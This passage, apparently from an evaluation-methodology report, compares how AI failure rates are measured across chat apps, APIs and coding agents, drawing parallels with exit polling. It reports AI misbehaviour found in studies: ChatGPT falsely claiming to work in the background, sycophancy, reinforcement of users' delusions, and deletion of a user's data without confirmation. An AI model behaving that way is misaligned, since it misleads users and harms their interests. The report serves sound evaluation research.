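| 3,000 | 100 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 7.2 |

The first 300 cases reduce the limit by a factor of almost a hundred, which no amount of extra chat data could have done. If the missing channel's true rate were 50 per 100,000, as in the original example, evaluators who sampled 100,000 cases from it would find about 50 failures and put the overall rate at 26 per 100,000, give or take about 6.

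### Rare failures and people who don't answer

A sample of a few hundred is enough to rule out a disastrous failure rate, but not to show that a model is safe. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases has less than a one in ten chance of turning up in a random sample of 10,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much clean results should change an evaluator's mind by comparing the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at some rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. With 520 test prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench set, and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, so the evaluator has learned very little. Reducing the ratio to one tenth takes 458 clean cases if the higher rate is 1 in 100 but,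 by the same formula, about 460,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

These figures also assume that the evaluator notices every failure. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour nobody had described before. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000 for a sample of that size. But they assumed their automated audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours at once. These assumptions raised the smallest rate they could expect to detect to 2.86 per 100,000.

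Evaluators can use fewer cases if they sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the imbalance afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Suppose they can identify the 1 percent of a channel's requests in which a serious failure is possible. A sample of 3,000 such requests with no failures limits the failure rate among them to 1 in 1,000, and therefore to 1 in 100,000 across the channel. A random sample of the whole channel would need 300,000 cases to reach the same limit. The method works only if the other 99 percent of requests are as harmless as the evaluators think.

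For pollsters, the more serious weakness is nonresponse, which is far worse in these surveys than at the polling place. In 2024, VoteCast's response rate among people drawn from voter files was 3.1 percent. Even when every postal voter has a chance of being selected, most of the responses may come from people who like taking surveys.

Pollsters know something about the people who don't reply, because those people are on the list the sample was drawn from. SSRS's weighting uses voter-file information such as region, past turnout and how people voted in 2024. SSRS also invites more people from groups that standing panels tend to miss, including strong Trump supporters, infrequent voters and people under 30.

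Low response rates make random samples expensive, so pollsters now rely heavily on people who volunteered for online panels. Such panels supplied about two-thirds of VoteCast's interviews in 2024. In 2026 the panel company Verasight supplied 52,414 interviews to the Voter Poll, which PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes as a survey of about 80,000 voters. Verasight recruits some of its members at random and others through internet advertising. It says its 2025 interviews came within 1.5 points of the official result on average across six contests. This is a good record, but it depends on weights that pollsters have tested over many elections, and evaluators of AI have nothing comparable yet.

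### Testing the system that people use

The case for direct sampling is stronger in AI, because channels differ in their software as well as in their users. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the point as a function:

B = f(M, S, C)

The behaviour users see can depend on the model, the system around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface), and the context, including who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. A test of the model alone can't determine that behaviour unless the system and context are fixed or make no difference.

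Their example is a model that helps doctors. One hospital sends each question straight to the model and shows the doctor its first reply. Another uses software that makes the same model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers, while the second asks for the missing details. An evaluation of the model alone would give both systems the same score.

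This argument shows that such differences are possible, but not how large they usually are. Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small experiment, with 180 transcripts from three leading models in four set-ups. In one set-up, a prompt told the model to help users check its answers. The prompt raised one model to the maximum score on the scale for that quality and had no measurable effect on another. An average of 15 transcripts for each combination of model and set-up is too few to estimate rates, but the results suggest that evaluators can't measure the effect of a set-up once and apply the same correction to every model.

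The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reach a system the same way its users do, with its tools, filters and memory in place, but isolated so that a test can't affect live services. In the institute's examples of why this matters, a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, whereas a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous agent may pay out the wrong refund.

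Following this advice would give an evaluator realistic test conditions, but not necessarily a failure rate. The institute recommends listing the kinds of case a system may meet and choosing test cases from each, with extra attention to unusual ones where the risk is high. The evaluator needs cases drawn at random from real use to estimate how often a system fails in practice, or to use the rule of three.

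### Replaying the work of coding agents

OpenAI has tried directly sampling one of the channels that its ChatGPT study left out. Williams and colleagues took roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. A trajectory is the full record of a task, including the agent's messages, its commands and their results.

Replaying a trajectory is much harder than replaying a chat. A typical trajectory can include hundreds of tool calls, and many of them depend on things outside the conversation, such as the contents of a folder or the state of a server. If a new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the record contains no result for it. Running the unreleased model on the live systems would solve that problem, but the model could then leak data or damage files during the test, which is what the researchers want to predict and prevent.

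They used a second language model to imitate the tools. When the new model issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. On its own, it had to invent a great deal, so the team gave it four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that the same command could get the same result, including any temporary faults in a service
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands that needed no outside access
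- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would have returned

To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator, a model based on GPT-5.4, pairs of continuations from the same starting point. One was real and the other simulated, in random order, and the discriminator had to pick the real one. The simulation wins when the discriminator picks wrongly, so a perfect imitation would win 50 percent of the time. The simulation won 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent with all four. The test was not easy, because the team had alternately improved the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds.

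A win rate near 50 percent means only that GPT-5.4, the discriminator, couldn't tell simulated from real. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so both may miss the same details, and a detail too small for the discriminator to notice might still determine whether an agent misbehaves. Comparing failure rates gives more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 continued trajectories that originally came from GPT-5.4, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. The team also forecast rates for GPT-5.5.

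The study is the best evidence so far that evaluators can sample an agentic channel and replay it safely. But it sampled only OpenAI's employees, who work on one company's code and presumably know their own product unusually well, and only trajectories for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. A pollster who surveyed postal voters only among the polling firm's own staff would have a similar problem. To learn about Codex in general, OpenAI would have to sample outside customers, whose files and servers it can't copy so easily.

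### Thousands of products behind one API

Postal voters in a given contest all fill in much the same ballot, but the API serves thousands of products. A sample of its traffic would mix invoice software with study apps and customer-service agents. Critics of direct sampling can fairly object that the API isn't one channel, and that an average failure rate across it may not describe any one product.

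Pollsters have a partial answer, because voters are also spread over thousands of precincts. They favour busy precincts when they draw a sample, and they also stratify, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. VoteCast stratified its voter-file sample by state, race, likely party preference and likelihood of responding.

A developer could sort API products into types, such as customer service, coding tools, document processing and unattended agents. Within each type, it would sample products with probability proportional to their use, then take perhaps 1,000 random requests from each sampled product. This would give a failure rate for each type, and the developer could weight these rates by each type's share of traffic to get an overall rate.

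The number of products matters more than the number of requests. Many faults come from a product's set-up, such as a badly written system prompt, and tend to affect either a large part of its traffic or none of it. If the developer draws 100 products, checks 100,000 requests and finds no such fault, the rule of three still applies to the 100 products, so products with the fault could account for up to 3 percent of use. To reach the same limit for each of ten types, the developer would need to examine 1,000 products.

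Developers already measure API use for billing, which gives them a partial sampling frame. But one customer may run several products through the same account, and another may resell access to companies the developer doesn't know about. Customers would have to declare what each product is for, or the developer would have to infer it from the requests. Failure rates for different types of product can be combined only if they all use the same definition of failure. Singapore AISI regards comparing results across different deployments as an open problem.

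Customers would have to give up more, because they would need to let someone examine their system prompts and a sample of their requests, which may contain medical records or trade secrets. For products that act on live systems, they would also have to supply safe copies of their tools, or enough records for a simulator to imitate the tools. Nubank's engineers already test their own agents with synthetic tool responses, so a large company can do this, but a small one may have no such test setup.

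Some measures can limit the intrusion. The institute notes that sensitive deployments may require an evaluator to work on the customer's premises, and advises anonymising data early. A developer could also send its automated grader to the customer, who would run it locally and return only the number of failures. The developer would then have to trust that the customer ran the grader on a random sample.

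Some customers would still refuse, so nonresponse would remain a problem. Banks and hospitals would probably refuse more often than the makers of study apps, and AI failures in their products may do more harm. The developer would at least know how much traffic each refusing customer sends, and could give more weight to similar customers who agreed. If every hospital refused, the developer would have no similar customers to weight and would have to report hospital products as unmeasured.

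## The case for correcting results after release

A developer that can't sample a channel before release may still learn afterwards what happened there. Its early estimate can then be rough, if real outcomes soon replace it and nobody takes irreversible action before then. American exit polls depend on these conditions. *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International, 2005) reports that interviewers' results in 2004 were further from the votes in their own precincts than in any of the four previous presidential elections. The networks' consortium still projected no wrong winners, because in close races it waited until officials had counted much of the vote.

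### Weighting to the official count

Merkle explains that pollsters weight the exit poll to the actual vote after the polls close. Suppose 55 percent of an exit poll's respondents voted for candidate A and 45 percent for candidate B, but the actual vote was 50–50. The pollster gives each respondent who voted for A a weight of 50/55, or about 0.91, and each who voted for B a weight of 50/45, or about 1.11. In a sample of 1,000, A's 550 voters then count as 500 people, and B's 450 voters also count as 500.

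The pollster doesn't need to know why the sample was wrong, because the weights are the same whether B's supporters voted by post or walked past the interviewer.

This correction fixes the total, which is public by then. People still consult exit polls because officials don't record voters' ages or reasons. Breakdowns by age or reason are accurate only if the B voters whom interviewers missed resemble the ones they met. Suppose 30 percent of the B voters in the sample are under 45. If half of B's voters voted by post, and only 10 percent of those are under 45, the true figure for B is 20 percent.

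| | A's voters under 45 | B's voters under 45 | A's share of the under-45 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample before weighting | 40% | 30% | 62% |
| Sample after weighting | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| Whole electorate | 40% | 20% | 67% |

Weighting has made the total exactly right but the figure for younger voters less accurate, because it gave more weight to the B voters in the sample, who were younger than B's voters as a whole.

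In 2004 the pollsters weighted their results to the vote count in each region of a state, which accounts for some of these differences. They left telephone respondents out of this weighting because they weren't sure they could assign them to a region. In Tennessee, Texas and Washington, which had many early and postal voters, the regional figures then didn't match the actual vote, and the pollsters had to redo the weighting after the election.

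After matching their polls to the official count, the pollsters still had two estimates of Bush's share of the Hispanic vote. It was 44 percent in the national exit poll and 40 percent in the combined state polls, although both sets of tables put him at about 51 percent overall. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International attribute the difference to the small number of precincts in the national sample, not to postal votes. Hispanic voters were the largest group in only 11 of its 250 precincts, and two of those appeared to be mostly Cuban, a group that leans Republican. The two estimates were within sampling error of each other, and the pollsters could not tell from the official count which was closer.

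### Finding the cause of an error

Before that adjustment, the 2004 national exit poll showed Kerry ahead 51 percent to 48 percent. Bush won by 2.5 points, so the poll's margin was off by 5.5 points.

To find out why, the pollsters examined vote returns from 1,460 of the precincts where they had interviewed. State estimates based on the actual votes in those precincts were good, so the choice of precincts had not caused the error. It arose within the precincts, where the interviews overstated Kerry's margin by 6.5 points on average. The error was about as large with touch-screen and optical-scan machines as with punch cards, so the pollsters found no support for claims that someone had rigged the equipment.

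That left the voters and the interviewers as possible sources of the error. About 53 percent of sampled voters completed a questionnaire, and the pollsters calculated that rates of 56 percent among Kerry voters and 50 percent among Bush voters would explain the whole error. Nobody measured those two rates, because interviewers don't learn how people who refuse voted, so the evidence is indirect. The average error was 5.3 points where interviewers stood inside the polling place and 12.3 where they had to stay more than 100 feet away. The error was still almost 4 points where interviewers had to approach every voter, so their choice of whom to approach can't be the full explanation.

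Response rates in the most partisan precincts fit the theory badly. If Bush voters had refused more often everywhere, the rates should have been lowest in Bush strongholds. They were 56 percent in the 40 precincts where Bush won more than 80 percent of the vote and 53 percent in the 90 where Kerry did. Both groups were small, and Bush voters may have behaved differently where they were in a minority. The pollsters kept their explanation but found it "difficult to pinpoint precisely" why Kerry voters were more willing to take part.

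Pollsters need to know what caused an error to fix it in the next poll. In 2004, only 500 telephone interviews represented the early and absentee voters, who made up nearly a fifth of the electorate, and the pollsters wanted more. But a pollster who assumed that this small sample had caused the error, and spent the whole budget on enlarging it, would not have fixed the problem at the polling places. Williams and colleagues likewise needed a second set of simulations before they could trace most of their largest errors for GPT-5.4 to the simulated environment.

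### Counting one channel at a time

Pollsters also have to wait for the whole count, since officials may count one channel before another. In Pennsylvania in 2020, state law stopped officials from processing postal ballots before election day, as WHYY's *Why AP hasn’t called Pennsylvania* explains, and the votes cast in person came in faster. Trump led by 675,000 votes early on Wednesday and declared victory, OPB (2020) reported. By 7 p.m. that day his lead was down to 249,263, according to WHYY, and by early Friday Biden was about 6,000 ahead. Pennsylvania Elections' *2020 Presidential Election* (2021) gives the final figures:

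| Channel | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Election day | 1,409,341 | 2,731,230 |
| Post | 1,995,691 | 595,538 |
| Provisional ballots | 53,168 | 50,874 |

Biden won Pennsylvania in 2020 by 80,555 votes. Trump had 65 percent of the election-day vote, 23 percent of the postal vote and 49 percent overall. If a pollster had weighted a perfectly accurate sample to match the election-day votes alone, the correction would have overstated Trump's share by 16 points.

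Early counts don't always lean the same way, so analysts can't correct them by subtracting a standard amount. Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021), in *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift*, tracked the reported votes hour by hour in every state. One hour after the polls closed, Biden was roughly four points above his final share of 52.3 percent of the two-party vote, probably because some places had processed postal ballots in advance and reported them first. Five hours later he was 0.9 points below it. After a full day, with about 90 percent of votes reported, the candidate who went on to lose the state was ahead in only two states, Georgia and Pennsylvania.

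A new AI model may have a similar first week. Many chat app users start using it as soon as it becomes the default, whereas a company that calls the API may stay on the old version until its engineers have tested the new one. A failure rate from that week would then mostly reflect use in the chat app. Pennsylvania's officials eventually counted and published the postal votes, but nobody is required to collect and publish the equivalent data for the API.

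### Measuring a model in use

The most direct way to check a forecast after release is to rerun its automated grader on real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT. If the team rewrites the grader's instructions between the two runs, it cannot tell a change in the model from a change in the grading.

Even a fixed grader makes mistakes, and they matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails at a rate p, the grader catches a share t of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the good replies, the measured rate is

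tp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the model fails 10 times per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. The grader will flag about 18 replies per 100,000, 8 of them real failures and 10 false alarms. People can remove the false alarms by checking the flagged replies, but they won't find the two failures the grader missed. The production rate is therefore a weaker standard than an official count, which election officials can check against the ballots.

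Developers might also use a production rate from one channel to correct forecasts for the others. If failures in the chat app are 50 percent more common than forecast, a developer could raise the API forecast by 50 percent too. This assumes that both forecasts are off by the same proportion, and exit pollsters make the same kind of assumption about the voters they missed. The assumption would be reasonable if the model itself caused the error, but not if the cause was, say, a faulty imitation of the chat app's search tool.

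A fixed grader finds only the kinds of failure that someone has described to it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find other kinds from users' reactions. An AI model reads past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, looks for people who became more frustrated or upset, and considers whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change. AI models then group the cases into themes.

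In one case, a user reported feeling a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT, relying on outdated sources, insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. In another, it said it would keep working in the background, gave delivery times, and said it couldn't do the work only after the user had waited for hours.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Searching these conversations is therefore a good way to find violations, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because many violations won't upset the user. In one example, ChatGPT polished a message for a user who was asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The search found this conversation only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

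The method also needs a person in the conversation. If a program sends ten thousand invoices through the API and the model misreads one, nobody is there to express annoyance. The company may notice weeks later and complain to its supplier, but that complaint wouldn't appear in the developer's logs.

### Faults in some channels but not others

Anthropic has twice published accounts of faults that users encountered after release, and both times the damage depended on the channel. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public notice at the time, says one bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and that detailed user reports helped isolate the faults.

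Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent requests to the wrong servers and gives rates for three channels. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies use Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On Google's Vertex AI, a similar service, it affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests, so the Bedrock peak was at least 450 times as high. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

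The 30 percent can't be compared directly with the other two figures, because it is a share of users and they are shares of requests. If each request has a 0.18 percent chance of being misrouted, independently of the rest, someone who sends 200 requests has a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.9982²⁰⁰). Claude Code's rate per request could therefore have been the same as Bedrock's peak rate. Developers would have to publish rates in the same units before anyone could combine them across channels.

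The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared in April 2026. It traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related agent products, none of which affected the API:

| Change | Start | End | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make replies faster | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
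| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

An evaluator who had tested the same models through the API throughout those weeks would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests and its employees' everyday use did not reproduce the problems at first either. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and even when they tested the public version, an unrelated display change hid the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Because each change affected different users at different times, the overall pattern looked like a vague general decline, and at first Anthropic could not easily tell the reports from ordinary complaints.

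These cases are good evidence that measurement after release finds faults that tests before release miss, but they give less reason to think it finds them quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

They also mean that a correction goes out of date. An election result is final, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation stays valid only until the developer next updates the model. The article is mainly about future models that keep learning from their users. It suggests that regulators monitor such models continuously, and that a model be evaluated again whenever it drifts too far from the tested version.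 Today's models don't learn in that way, but an evaluation can go out of date even without retraining. In the three changes in 2026, the developer altered only a setting, some code and a line of instructions, and any failure rate measured in Claude Code the week before no longer applied.

### Harm before the correction

The main objection to relying on later measurement is that some harm is permanent. A wrong exit poll doesn't change any votes, and the official count replaces it within days or weeks. A model's failures affect people while the developer is still collecting data. One of Sheahan's users made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. Nothing looked wrong until the user ran the code and reported losing all their data.

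Developers can reply that they needn't release a model to everyone at once. In a staged release, they give the new version to a small share of users or requests first, then extend it if nothing goes wrong. After the faults of 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

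Suppose a product handles a million requests a day, and a new version fails on 10 of every 100,000. If the developer needs ten days to notice and withdraw it, a full release causes 1,000 failures, while a first stage with 1 percent of the traffic causes 10. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the developer would probably take longer to notice one failure a day than a hundred.

Rarer failures need a longer first stage. At 10,000 requests a day, the developer would need 30 days without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 using the rule of three. Developers under pressure to release may not wait that long. If a single failure would be a disaster, staging only reduces the chance that it happens before someone finds another warning sign. For such failures, evaluators have to do their work before release, using the methods in the two previous sections.

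Staging also brings back the original problem if the first stage covers only one channel. If Anthropic had tried its three changes on its own staff first, it would probably have approved them. It did spend several weeks internally testing the instruction to keep replies short, and the evaluations it ran showed no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set and found a 3 percent drop on one test. A developer would likewise learn little from a first stage in the chat app about failures, such as the deletion bug, that occur only when a coding agent resumes a session after an hour's break.

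The developer can avoid this by including a small share of every channel in the first stage, but small channels then supply very few cases. One percent of a product with 20,000 requests a day is 200 requests a day, or 3,000 over fifteen days. If none of those failed, the developer could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000.

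## Does the same request get the same answer in every channel?

A ballot means the same thing however a voter casts it, but a model may answer the same request differently in the chat app and through the API. Evaluators who reweight chat data need to know how much difference this makes.

The difference between the two channels has two parts. Suppose requests of kind k make up a share pₖ of the chat app's traffic and qₖ of the API's, and fail at a rate rₖ in the app and aₖ through the API. Adding up over all kinds of request, the API's overall failure rate minus the app's is

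Σ (qₖ − pₖ)rₖ + Σ qₖ(aₖ − rₖ)

Reweighting removes the first sum, which comes from the mix of requests, but not the second, which comes from the system. In the earlier invented example of an API without the chat app's safety filter, the app failed 10 times per 100,000 and the API 99.5 times. Of that 89.5 difference, 40 came from the mix of requests and 49.5 from the missing filter.

Researchers can measure the second part on its own by sending identical requests through both channels. Several groups outside the AI companies have now done so.

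### Nine benchmarks in two channels

The most thorough of these tests is the Stanford audit by Wang and colleagues. It covered seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash at low and high reasoning settings. The team used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six measure general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the team selected 858 especially informative questions from these. The other three measure social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

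Between March and May 2026, the team put every question to every system five times in each channel. Their software opened a new chat for each question, waited until all the sessions were ready, and submitted the question to the apps and the APIs within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to fall between the two answers. The team scored about 102,000 answers, using the same procedure for both channels.

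Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and all seven systems did worse in the app. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the systems failed about 12 items in 100 through the API and 15 in the app, so the failure rate was more than a quarter higher in the app. The apps were also slightly less consistent. Two attempts at the same question agreed in 94.8 percent of cases, compared with 96.9 percent through the API.

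The largest gap was in sycophancy. In this test, called AITA, a model judges posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post is paired with a version that reverses the roles, so that the writer is now in the wrong. A model that takes the writer's side both times counts as sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this in 72.6 percent of pairs through the API and 44.2 percent in the app, a gap of 28.4 points. It was therefore sycophantic about twice as often in the app.

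An evaluator who tested only the API would therefore have been too optimistic about the apps, while one with only chat data would have been too pessimistic about the API without a system prompt, which is how the team tested it. Companies that build products on the API usually write their own system prompts, so the 3.4 points can't be used as a general correction for API products.

The team also ranked the seven systems in each channel and compared the rankings using a correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, which probably overstates the difference between the channels. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, all the API scores lay between about 92 and 96 percent, so tiny differences were enough to change the order, and the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual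 questions, the API scores ranged from 14 to 63 percent, and the rankings were nearly identical (0.96). For that test, a buyer choosing between a strong model and a much weaker one could rely on either channel.

The main limitation is that the team could not rule out different model versions in the two channels, so some of the gap may not come from the surrounding software. A reweighted estimate would be wrong in either case. Evaluators could avoid a version mismatch if companies said which version they were serving, but to account for the software they would need access to the app's hidden instructions and filters. The audit also used test questions, which are shorter and tidier than much of what people type into a chatbot.

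### Making the API behave like the app

If evaluators could reproduce the app's conditions through the API, they could replay any request under either set of conditions instead of assuming that the two were alike. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding system prompts, already circulating publicly, for the apps. They had prompts for five of the systems, which gave 45 combinations of system and benchmark.

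The prompts made the API's answers less consistent, much like the app's, but did not close the gap in accuracy. The team puts the average size of that gap, regardless of direction, at 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the published differences for the 45 combinations gives smaller figures, 3.8 and 4.2, but again no improvement. The results on AITA show how unpredictable the effect was:

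| System | API | API with the app's presumed prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The figures are percentages of pairs without sycophancy. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the prompt brought the API score within about two points of the app's. For Gemini, it pushed the API score past the app's, and for Claude Opus, it moved the API score further from the app's. The circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still work better.

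Other API settings helped even less. The team varied the randomness of the model's word choice and found no significant change in accuracy in any of eight tests. Varying the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight other tests.

Some of the remaining gap may come from filters that outsiders can't switch on or off. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 during one week in October 2025, using the same short instruction on the web and through the API. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was moderated, meaning that the model had filtered or held back some of its answer. GPT-4o classed 18 percent of each model's web replies as moderated, compared with 9 percent of Gemini's API replies and 13 percent of GPT-5's.

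The direction of this difference is more convincing than its size. For GPT-5, the difference is five statements out of 100. A separate classifier flagged 82 percent of all web replies and 58 percent of API replies. Its results also showed the web as stricter, but gave a very different estimate of how common moderation was. When GPT-4o judged which reply in a pair was more moderated, its answers matched those of the human judges only about half the time.

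Personalisation is even harder to imitate, because each user's history is different. The Stanford audit switched personalisation off, but two of its researchers had already helped test its effects in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025). For that study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the replies. The researchers sent the same prompts to the same models through the API. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla in 93 percent of API replies but only 35 percent of replies from real accounts.

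More variety isn't necessarily worse, and 13 prompts are too few to show how often personalisation causes mistakes. The team also deliberately chose benchmark questions on which the models' answers already varied. But they found a promising way to imitate real accounts by adding an invented description of the user to an API request, which made recommendations at least as varied as those in real accounts. Evaluators would still need to match the descriptions to the product's actual users, and only the company has the data to do that properly.

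### Conversations of twenty turns

Small differences between channels have little chance to build up in a single question and answer. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, therefore tested longer conversations, after news reports of chatbots encouraging users' delusions. They began with 14 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracy theories and signs of mania. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was open to strange ideas, and each conversation continued for 20 turns.

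The Princeton-led team ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, which made 56 conversations. For the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional support. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several. The average scores per reply were:

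| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, where its score for referring the user to outside help was about 40 times as high. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app, but with only 14 conversations in each channel, the difference in harmful behaviour could easily have been chance. The graders also agreed only moderately with each other. The large gap for GPT-4o is still hard to dismiss, because it appeared whether people or a language model graded the conversations.

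That gap also narrowed as the conversations went on. GPT-4o at first reinforced delusions and escalated the mood more strongly through the API, but after about 15 turns both behaviors had risen to a similar level in the app. An evaluator who compared the channels using short conversations would have overestimated the difference in long ones. A correction would therefore have to account for conversation length, even if the subject and opening message were the same.

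### Names that don't identify a fixed model

OpenAI's documentation said that the API name the Princeton team used for GPT-5 pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was running, so the model behind the name could change without warning. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results from early October 2025 with another benchmark's results from mid-August, using the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones. A language model graded both sets, and two snapshots can't show when or why the change happened, but API measurements from August no longer described the model in October.

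A change can also affect only one channel. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement used real ideas from evolutionary biology to justify the pseudo-scientific claim that migration harms a people's genetic interests. One of the models was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

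In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. About a week later, they had settled at an average of 71.0. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. Between the two periods, Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no explanation. An evaluator who watched only the API would have missed the change.

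A newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave almost the same rating in both channels in late November, 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later, under the same model name, the API average was 75.0 and the web average was 5.5. Thirteen of the 15 web replies were simply "0", and the researchers suspect a malfunction rather than a change of judgement.

Other models in the same study were much steadier. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 20.0 through the API and 20.6 on the web, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 15.0 and 17.0. The study used only one disputed statement, and the researchers did the web tests by hand, so Grok's results are better evidence that a gap can change suddenly than that gaps usually do.

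Outsiders are unlikely to learn of such changes from official documents. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine companies disclose about the models they offer through their own APIs. All nine use dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that keeps a developer on one fixed version. Only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for instance, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

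None of the nine published enough for an outsider to match an API reply to a safety evaluation of the exact version that produced it. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 ICML conference paper reviewing documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies, reached the same conclusion about all 13. These reviews measure disclosure, so they don't show how often companies make unannounced changes. But an evaluator who finds a difference between channels usually can't tell whether the company has changed the model, its instructions or something else.

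### Carrying an old gap forward

Evaluators could accept a difference between channels if it stayed the same, as British exit pollsters assume it does for postal voters. The Stanford scores can be used to test this assumption on AI models, although Wang and colleagues did not use them that way.

The BBQ benchmark for social bias tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different groups. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9 percent in the app and 91.5 through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 90.8 in the app. Subtracting GPT 5.3 Instant's 2.4-point gap predicts an API score of 88.4, but the actual score was 92.8, so the corrected forecast was off by 4.4 points. The uncorrected app score would have been off by only 2.0.

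This is one chosen case, and it compares two kinds of model, since GPT 5.4 Thinking reasons before it answers and GPT 5.3 Instant is built to reply quickly. The original gap may not have been very reliable either. In a separate check, the team ran BBQ on GPT 5.3 Instant from three ChatGPT accounts and got scores of 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. The differences between accounts were not statistically significant, but the lowest score was below the API's, so an evaluator using only that account would have started with a gap in the other direction.

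The same calculation for all nine benchmarks gives a more favourable result:

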